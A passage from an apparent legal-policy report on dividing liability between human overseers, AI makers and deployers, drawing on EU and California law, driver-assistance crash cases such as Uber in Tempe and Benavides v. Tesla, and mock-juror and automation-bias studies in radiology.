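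Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Campaigns against other kinds of shared liability have left this rule in place. For example, ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill from a conservative group that drafts laws for American states, limits joint liability but not vicarious liability. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it pays her share and may also owe something for its own choices, such as how many scans it gave her. Payments are then mainly between the hospital and the maker. The radiologist is not fully protected, because a few employers have recovered the money from the employee. An English employer did so for its insurer's benefit in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). She may also lose her job or her licence. Vicarious liability doesn't protect freelance overseers, and it doesn't cover the AI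 system's errors, because software is not an employee.

### The doctrines and the axioms

Each doctrine treats the loss differently. In the table, full allocation means the liable parties cover all the loss except any share for the victim's own fault.

| Doctrine | Full allocation | Treats like contributions alike | Excuses a party that could not have prevented the loss | Where it leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
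| Negligence | Only if carelessness probably caused the loss | Sets no shares | Usually, but ignores personal limits | Everyone was careful, or no lapse probably mattered |
| Contributory negligence | No, if the victim was careless | No | As in negligence | Any careless victim |
| Pure comparative fault | Yes, if everyone can pay | In principle, though juries vary | As in negligence | As in negligence |
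| Comparative fault with a cutoff | No, past the cutoff | No, near the cutoff | As in negligence | Victims past the cutoff |
| Joint and several liability | Yes, if one liable party can pay | Only after contribution | Yes, if it was never liable | No liable party can pay |
| Several liability | Only if every liable party can pay | Yes, given the percentages | Yes, if it was never liable | Insolvent or immune parties |
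| Product liability | Yes, if a defect caused the loss | No, makers face a stricter test | Not always | Errors without a defect |
| Vicarious liability | Adds a payer for the employee's share | No | No, the employer pays regardless | Overseers who are not employees |

Courts combine these doctrines, and a combination can work better than any one of them alone. For instance, joint and several liability with contribution lets the victim recover the full loss from any liable wrongdoer. The wrongdoers can then dispute whether the division between them satisfies symmetry.

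The law also handles rather well an awkward case in which a doctor owed more under the Shapley value for sensibly overriding a wrong recommendation. In a negligence case she would owe nothing, because the override was reasonable, and a careless maker would owe the whole remaining loss of 60. This gives up symmetry, since the doctor and the AI side made identical contributions. The impossibility theorem still applies, however. A technician who carelessly patches a machine, and so rules out a proper repair, could owe more than if she had ignored the fault.

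### European law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so the older rules still cover tools sold before then. (Many summaries give a date one day later, as the original text did before the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it.) The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's, but not if it only uses one that it bought.

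A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its instructions, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. This narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described with his adaptive lift. A maker that still controls the software can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but it can by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

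The most important rule for overseers is that the maker's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage along with a defect. If the haemorrhage tool was defective, its maker owes the patient the full 100 however carelessly the radiologist read the scan, and can then seek a contribution from her or the hospital under national law. The victim's own fault can reduce the award, however, so the warehouse worker who looked away may lose part of her compensation, even though a similar lapse by the radiologist would not reduce the patient's.

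The European Union directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court presumes a defect if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to. It may also have to presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption. The presumptions address the weakness of Blackstone consistency, under which a maker gains from keeping poor records. But the first presumption applies only to evidence that the defendant has, and the hospital usually holds the evidence of how overseers worked. The AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but victims have three years to bring a claim.

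A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims prove fault, including against deployers, through presumptions about causation and a right to evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a careless hospital or radiologist still depend on each country's own fault rules. The proposal would have given this patient only limited help, because its preamble excluded harm caused by a person who had taken an AI system's advice into account, on the ground that such harm is no harder to trace than any other human mistake. That reasoning doesn't account for how much a misleading score can influence what the person does.

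### Duties to make oversight work

The AI Act regulates oversight before anything goes wrong. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Like adding a second reviewer at the approval gate, this may leave nobody responsible for a wrongful refusal.

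The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer such as a hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which would normally include the haemorrhage tool. A maker that has sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting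 the new requirements as long as its design stays the same, so an interface that nobody can oversee properly could remain on sale for years.

Once Article 14 applies, it could also help people claim compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm that occurred. A patient who showed that nobody could oversee the tool effectively could rely on this presumption if the court accepted that Article 14 is such a requirement. Because the Act mentions automation bias, a maker would also struggle to argue that over-reliance was an unforeseeable use.

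### California's ban on one defence

California has taken a narrower approach with AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

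A claimant must still prove negligence or a defect, because the statute does not itself make anyone liable. The maker of Matthias's lift could no longer argue that the lift acted on its own, but could argue that the maker had no way to foresee what the lift would learn. In many cases these arguments will be nearly the same, so courts will have to decide how much of the first a maker can still use by presenting it as the second.

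Under AB 316, the maker cannot blame the AI system, but it can still blame the radiologist, because she is a person. When Nguyen and colleagues took the AI off the verdict form, some of its share of the fault moved to the user and the victim. AB 316 does not settle who should take over that share. California's rules of pure comparative fault and joint liability for economic losses limit the damage to victims, but a maker can still argue that the overseer should bear a larger share.

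### Does a duty of oversight protect people or find someone to blame?

Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, but none on the overseer personally. In theory this protects her, but when a hospital trains her and shows her the stop button, it also creates evidence that she could have prevented the harm.

Ben Green thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms often does more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies with this requirement and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Green also found that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable, while accountability shifts from the agencies and companies that chose them to front-line staff. Green would require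 an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit its case to public review.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers for adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, as if the combination would have the strengths of both. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, slow things down or bear liability. These roles need different conditions, and a person can be liable for errors without being able to correct them. They propose regulating the person and the machine as one system.

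In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that Article 14 requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on fatigue, workload and training, which the deployer controls. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a matching duty. They also worry that providers will merely print a notice, or will encourage overseers to distrust correct outputs, which causes problems of its own.

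Breaches would be difficult to prove. One missed bleed doesn't prove that the radiologist was biased towards the tool, since she might have missed it anyway. Experts would need a pattern, such as time stamps showing that she approved scan after scan within seconds. In other fields there may be no agreed right answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. This fails its provider's fairness threshold, but an overseer might still judge the process fair. They want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does.

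Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that end users have the final responsibility for using a service because they decide whether to accept it, and that terms and conditions often confirm this. The argument has some force for a company that chooses to run an AI agent on its own systems, but much less for an employee who did not choose the tool and can't see its mistakes. Part of it fails outright under European law, because the product liability directive bars a maker from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

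The critics show that requiring an overseer is not enough, but not that people would be safer without one. In the running example, a fully attentive overseer prevents 30 of every 100 in losses from the tool's errors, and removing her role would give up that protection. Repealing the duty would also remove the provider's obligation to build a usable interface and the overseer's best argument against an employer that gave her forty scans and no time. Moving oversight earlier may be part of the remedy, as with the AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence within limits set beforehand. Only some of the failures that could lead such an agent to cause harm implicate the overseer. The account from Baum and colleagues lets us ask whether the limits were badly chosen, badly translated into instructions or ignored by the agent, or whether nobody checked the results.

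In a data protection case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender's decision depended heavily on it, even though a person at the lender formally made that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

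Courts could similarly read "effectively" in Article 14 by asking what share of errors overseers actually catch with their screen and workload. A measured catch rate of 30% would then be evidence about the maker's design and the hospital's staffing.

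## How has responsibility been divided after driver-assistance crashes?

A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. After a crash, logs and camera footage often show, to a fraction of a second, what the system detected and where the driver was looking. Few other kinds of oversight leave such good evidence of what the overseer could have done. Even so, investigators, prosecutors and juries have divided responsibility in quite different ways.

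### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

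| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
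| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

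Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning during that second. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber left such emergencies to the operator.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off, because Uber disabled them whenever its system was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's standard automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

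Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the impact.

About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. The company had reason to look, because its few checks in the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing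 failures when a system seldom fails.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame or apportion liability, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages.

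Prosecutors pursued the operator but not the company. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

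The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and she broke an explicit rule, so Uber's failures do not make her innocent. But others had chosen to disable the automatic braking, remove the second operator and leave the footage unwatched, and she was the only person convicted.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

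Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla after settling separately with McGee. According to Tesla's (2025) post-trial motion, they alleged three defects in Autopilot's design: it let McGee use it on an unsuitable road when the car could have used its location to prevent this, it checked his attention through his hands on the wheel instead of with a camera, and its automatic braking responded only to obstacles in the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's marketing had given drivers a false impression of safety, according to the law firm WSHB.

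Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that the plaintiffs' experts were only guessing that their proposed changes would have altered his behaviour. It also objected that jurors had heard about dissimilar accidents and Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars.

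In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, Tesla blamed the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victims were not in the Tesla, so the jury could blame its driver, McGee, without blaming the people seeking compensation.

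In August 2025 the jury found that both a defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the award totaled $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla and deter similar conduct. The remaining $129 million was compensation. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla owed only its share of the compensation, about $43 million. The rest was McGee's share, whether or not his settlement covered it.

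With the punitive damages, Tesla owed $243 million, or 74% of the total award, although it bore 33% of the fault. That percentage applied only to compensation for the victims' loss, and the punitive damages were added on top. Before the trial, Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

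Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending. The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July 2026 opposing any duty to adopt features not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

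The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory damages count. If the full $129 million counts, the limit is three times that, or $387 million, and the punitive award would stand. Tesla argues that only its own $43 million share counts, which would reduce the punitive damages to just under $130 million. Each percentage point of fault moved from Tesla to the driver would save Tesla about $1.3 million in compensation. If the court accepts Tesla's argument and sets the award at the limit, each point would also save it about $3.9 million in punitive damages.

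Tesla has settled other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, some in 2026. When a case settles, no jury divides the fault, so *Benavides* remains an unusual case in which a jury assigned a percentage of fault to both the driver and the manufacturer.

### The accelerator in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires constant supervision. He told police that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

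The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, found from the car's data that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to Notebookcheck.

Fortune (2026) reported that the findings suggested the software was not to blame. The findings make it hard to argue that the software chose that speed, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The data also do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. If he lost consciousness without warning and his foot fell on the pedal, he may not have been careless.

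McGee was also pressing his accelerator, yet Tesla lost *Benavides*, so pressing the pedal does not always make the driver solely responsible. The plaintiffs explained what they thought Tesla should have done differently before McGee reached for his phone. Plaintiffs making a similar claim over the Katy crash would need to identify a safeguard, such as limiting acceleration when the road ends at a house, and show that a reasonable maker would have included it even though drivers sometimes need full power.

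### Two chances and a division

To apply the formal rules to these crashes, we need two counterfactuals. One is the chance $p$ that an attentive overseer would have prevented the crash with the system as it was. The other is the chance $d$ that correct conduct by the AI side would have prevented it with the overseer as she was. If these chances are independent, the Shapley method divides a loss of 100 as follows:

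$$\text{overseer}=100\,p\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right),\qquad \text{AI side}=100\,d\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)$$

Neither side could have avoided the remaining loss, $100(1-p)(1-d)$. In the missed haemorrhage case, $d$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.3.

For Tempe, Volvo's simulation suggests a $d$ of 85%, if correct conduct means leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on. There is no such figure for *Benavides*, so the table below uses two-thirds, because it reproduces the jury's division if an attentive driver would certainly have avoided the crash. All the shares are illustrative, and neither the NTSB nor the jury calculated them.

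| Chance that an attentive person would have prevented the crash | Tempe: operator | Tempe: Uber | Tempe: unavoidable | *Benavides*: driver | *Benavides*: Tesla | *Benavides*: unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 | 68 | 9 | 27 | 53 | 20 |
| 80% | 46 | 51 | 3 | 53 | 40 | 7 |
| 100% | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

In Tempe, raising the estimate from 40% to 80% doubles the operator's share. The NTSB's finding that the operator would probably have had enough time to react supports a high estimate, but it applies to someone driving the car. Someone supervising an automated car must also decide whether it has detected the pedestrian and is about to brake, and Uber's system gave no sign that it had misclassified the pedestrian. Tests of attentive operators in that car might therefore give an estimate well below what the two to four seconds suggest.

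In *Benavides*, McGee's admission puts $p$ close to 100%. The Shapley method then gives Tesla at most half of the responsibility, however certain it is that a better design would have prevented the crash. The dispute is almost entirely about $d$, which Tesla puts at zero. If responsibility is instead divided in proportion to the two chances, a $d$ of only about 49% gives Tesla the jury's figure of 33%. The verdict is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about the car. The jury may also have been weighing how badly each party behaved, which neither calculation measures.

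A but-for test needs the same two counterfactuals, and counts both the overseer and the company as causes if each chance exceeds 50%.

### Safeguards that work by changing the overseer

The avoidable-loss function, as defined so far, holds everyone else's actions fixed. This causes a problem for safeguards meant to change what the overseer does. Suppose we excuse the prototype's errors and consider only Uber's failure to monitor its operators. If we hold Vasquez's actions fixed, her eyes stay on her phone whatever Uber does, so monitoring her would have prevented nothing. With $p$ at 80%, she bears 80, Uber bears nothing and the other 20 was unavoidable.

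That result is perverse, because the point of monitoring her was to stop her from watching her phone. The alternative is to ask what she would have done if Uber had been checking, given how she tended to respond to circumstances. Suppose monitoring would have kept her attentive 90% of the time. Monitoring alone would then have avoided 72 of the 100 units of loss. Her share falls to 44 and Uber's rises to 36, with 20 still unavoidable. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, so the safeguard was practical.

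Two of the three alleged defects in *Benavides*, inadequate attention checks and the lack of a restriction on where Autopilot worked, raise the same issue. Fixing them might have saved two people if McGee reached for his phone because he trusted Autopilot to drive, but would have made little difference if he would have reached for it at that moment in any car. A rule for dividing responsibility has to account for how a system's design affects its overseer's behavior, or it will ignore most of what makers can do to help overseers. Someone must then estimate how a particular person would have behaved, usually without direct evidence.

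The shares also depend on which parties are included. Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass, and Arizona law required her to yield. If we add her to the Tempe calculation, assuming that waiting would certainly have avoided the crash and keeping $p$ at 80%, she bears about 40% of the responsibility, Uber 31% and Vasquez 29%. The pedestrian's share is the largest because the Shapley value does not account for who brought a dangerous machine onto a public road. A court could correct this by adding weights for misconduct.

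### Moving the driver's share in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle part of the question before any crash. It creates a legal role, the *user-in-charge*, for a person who is in an authorised self-driving car and in a position to control it, but is not driving. While the system drives, she is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts. The company behind the system, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

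This protection applies only to cars that can drive safely and legally while nobody monitors them. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would not qualify as long as they depend on a driver's constant attention, and neither would Uber's prototype. Drivers using such systems in Britain keep their ordinary responsibilities. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself, which was one of the complaints in *Benavides*.

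The Act changes what counts as correct conduct. A user-in-charge who reads a newspaper is doing nothing wrong, so under the null-party axiom she bears no share of the responsibility, even if she would have seen the danger had she looked up.

Her duty returns when the car issues a *transition demand*, a signal telling her to take control within a set period. When the period ends, she loses the immunity whether or not she has taken over. The Act therefore requires that the period be long enough for her to prepare and take control safely, that the car keep driving safely in the meantime, and that it respond safely if she doesn't take over. Without these conditions, a maker could move responsibility to the driver just by sounding an alarm, even one as late as the alert from Uber's system, which sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

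The immunity applies to criminal offences. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates people hurt while an automated vehicle is driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, including the maker. Victims do not have to wait for the insurer and the maker to agree on their shares.

Much of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilot schemes for self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers cannot rely on the immunity before 2027.

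Some carmakers have offered to take on part of the driver's responsibility. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, a *conditionally automated* system, which means the driver can stop watching the road but must take over when asked. The system was designed for motorways, at limited speeds and in good conditions. International rules for such systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself.

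These promises cover the conditions in which the maker is most confident of its system, and they generally assume that the driver uses it properly. A maker could still dispute a claim by arguing that the driver ignored a transition demand. The useful evidence would then be when the car issued the demand, what the driver could see and hear, and how quickly attentive people take control of that car after reading or watching a film.

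## Who answers when a clinician follows or rejects AI advice?

Unlike a driver who ignores a transition demand, a doctor who ignores an AI system's advice usually breaks no rule set in advance, because she is free to decide for herself. Whether she was careless depends on what other doctors would have done, and the AI's advice may affect what they would have done too.

### Two ways to cause harm

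A patient usually has nothing to sue over when a clinician follows correct AI advice, or rejects incorrect advice for something better. Liability questions arise when the clinician follows incorrect advice or rejects correct advice.

American malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with the *standard of care*. Traditionally, this standard was custom. A doctor had to use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and expert witnesses described that custom to the jury. In some states, the standard is now what a reasonable physician would have done.

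The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to AI in 2019, in the medical journal *JAMA*. In their example, a hospital's AI tool recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. They argued that because the law favours standard care, a doctor who follows advice to depart from it takes on extra legal risk. On that view, the two harmful cases come out as follows:

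| What went wrong | The AI advised standard care | The AI advised something else |
|---|---|---|
| She followed wrong advice | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| She rejected right advice | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

The AI's advice doesn't affect the doctor's liability here, because she is not liable as long as she gives standard care. If she rejects unorthodox advice that would have saved the patient, the patient bears the loss, even though the doctor could have prevented all of it.

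More recent accounts describe the position as less settled. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, medical AI is not yet in customary use, and not using it is not yet negligent. A clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows wrong advice, and for disregarding available information if she rejects correct advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, but that ignoring an accurate tool could become negligent once using it is part of the standard of care. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places liability on the developer for tools that work correctly without a clinician.

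### The learned intermediary

A patient might also sue the maker for failing to warn about the tool's errors. The maker would probably rely on the *learned-intermediary doctrine*, under which a drug company normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. American courts developed the doctrine for prescription drugs, and a federal appeals court named it in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). Courts apply it to many medical devices too.

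The doctrine assumes that the doctor can act on the warning. She knows which patients to protect if a drug's label warns against giving it to people with kidney disease. But if a manual warns that a tool misses one small bleed in twenty, she still does not know which scan contains the missed bleed. The Restatement on products addresses this problem by requiring the maker to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk. Warning the patient would not reveal the bleed either, though it might lead him to ask for a second reading.

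### What mock jurors think of the doctor

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the 2019 account on potential jurors. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

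In Germany, judges rely heavily on independent medical experts whom the court appoints, so the opinions of doctors matter more there than those of the public. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. A higher average means a more reasonable decision:

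| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

On the 2019 account, giving standard care should protect a doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give five times the standard dose, but neither study found that it did. In the first study, participants judged her less reasonable than a doctor who followed that advice. In the later study, all three groups judged the two decisions about equally reasonable. Each group gave its lowest average rating to a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care, but that doctor had gone against both the AI and her profession.

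The legal advantage of accepting AI advice shrank between the two American samples, from 1.90 points to 0.71 for standard advice and from 0.54 to 0.13 for non-standard advice. Tobia and colleagues had expected it to grow as AI became more common. The comparison is rough because the question's wording changed slightly between the studies. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, without hearing opposing experts, and all but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale.

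### When the AI saw the bleed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues used a case much like the missed haemorrhage. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits*, an article by a company that sells radiology software, gives the percentages who held the radiologist liable:

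| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

The direction of this difference fits the Shapley value. When the AI also misses the bleed, both sides could have avoided some of the loss, so they share responsibility for it. When the AI flags the bleed, only the radiologist could still have prevented the remaining avoidable loss, so the radiologist is responsible for all of it.

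But a flag deserves less weight if many flags are false. When participants were told that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong, the proportion holding the radiologist liable for the flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A radiologist therefore has a much better defence if somebody has measured the tool's error rate and the court hears about it.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the way radiologists work with the tool affects how jurors judge them. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors, randomly divided into two groups, read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she reviewed the scan once, but only 53% did when she reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. The second review did not help the patient, so jurors may have been rewarding effort. They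 may also have reasoned that a bleed she missed twice was hard to see, which would be a sound reason to assign her less responsibility. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the newest research, which again suggests that disagreement is risky, with these doctors more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

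### How many errors clinicians catch

None of the jurors knew how often a careful radiologist would have caught the error. Several experiments have measured this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice or by choosing cases that a real tool gets wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced classified only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. These figures don't include readings of the same images without AI, so part of the difference may be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder.

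*Automation bias in action*, published by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Radiology* in July 2026, made that comparison. The researchers tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

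Applying a counterfactual rule requires one of these figures. Suppose the AI tool misses a cancer, an inattentive reader misses it too, and the loss is 100. If a correct AI output would have prevented the whole loss, the reader's Shapley share is half her chance of catching the cancer with full attention. She bears 35.5 if that chance is 71% and 19.5 if it is 39%. Under the ordinary but-for test, her lapse counts as a cause at 71% but not at 39%, so the choice of figure can decide whether she is liable at all.

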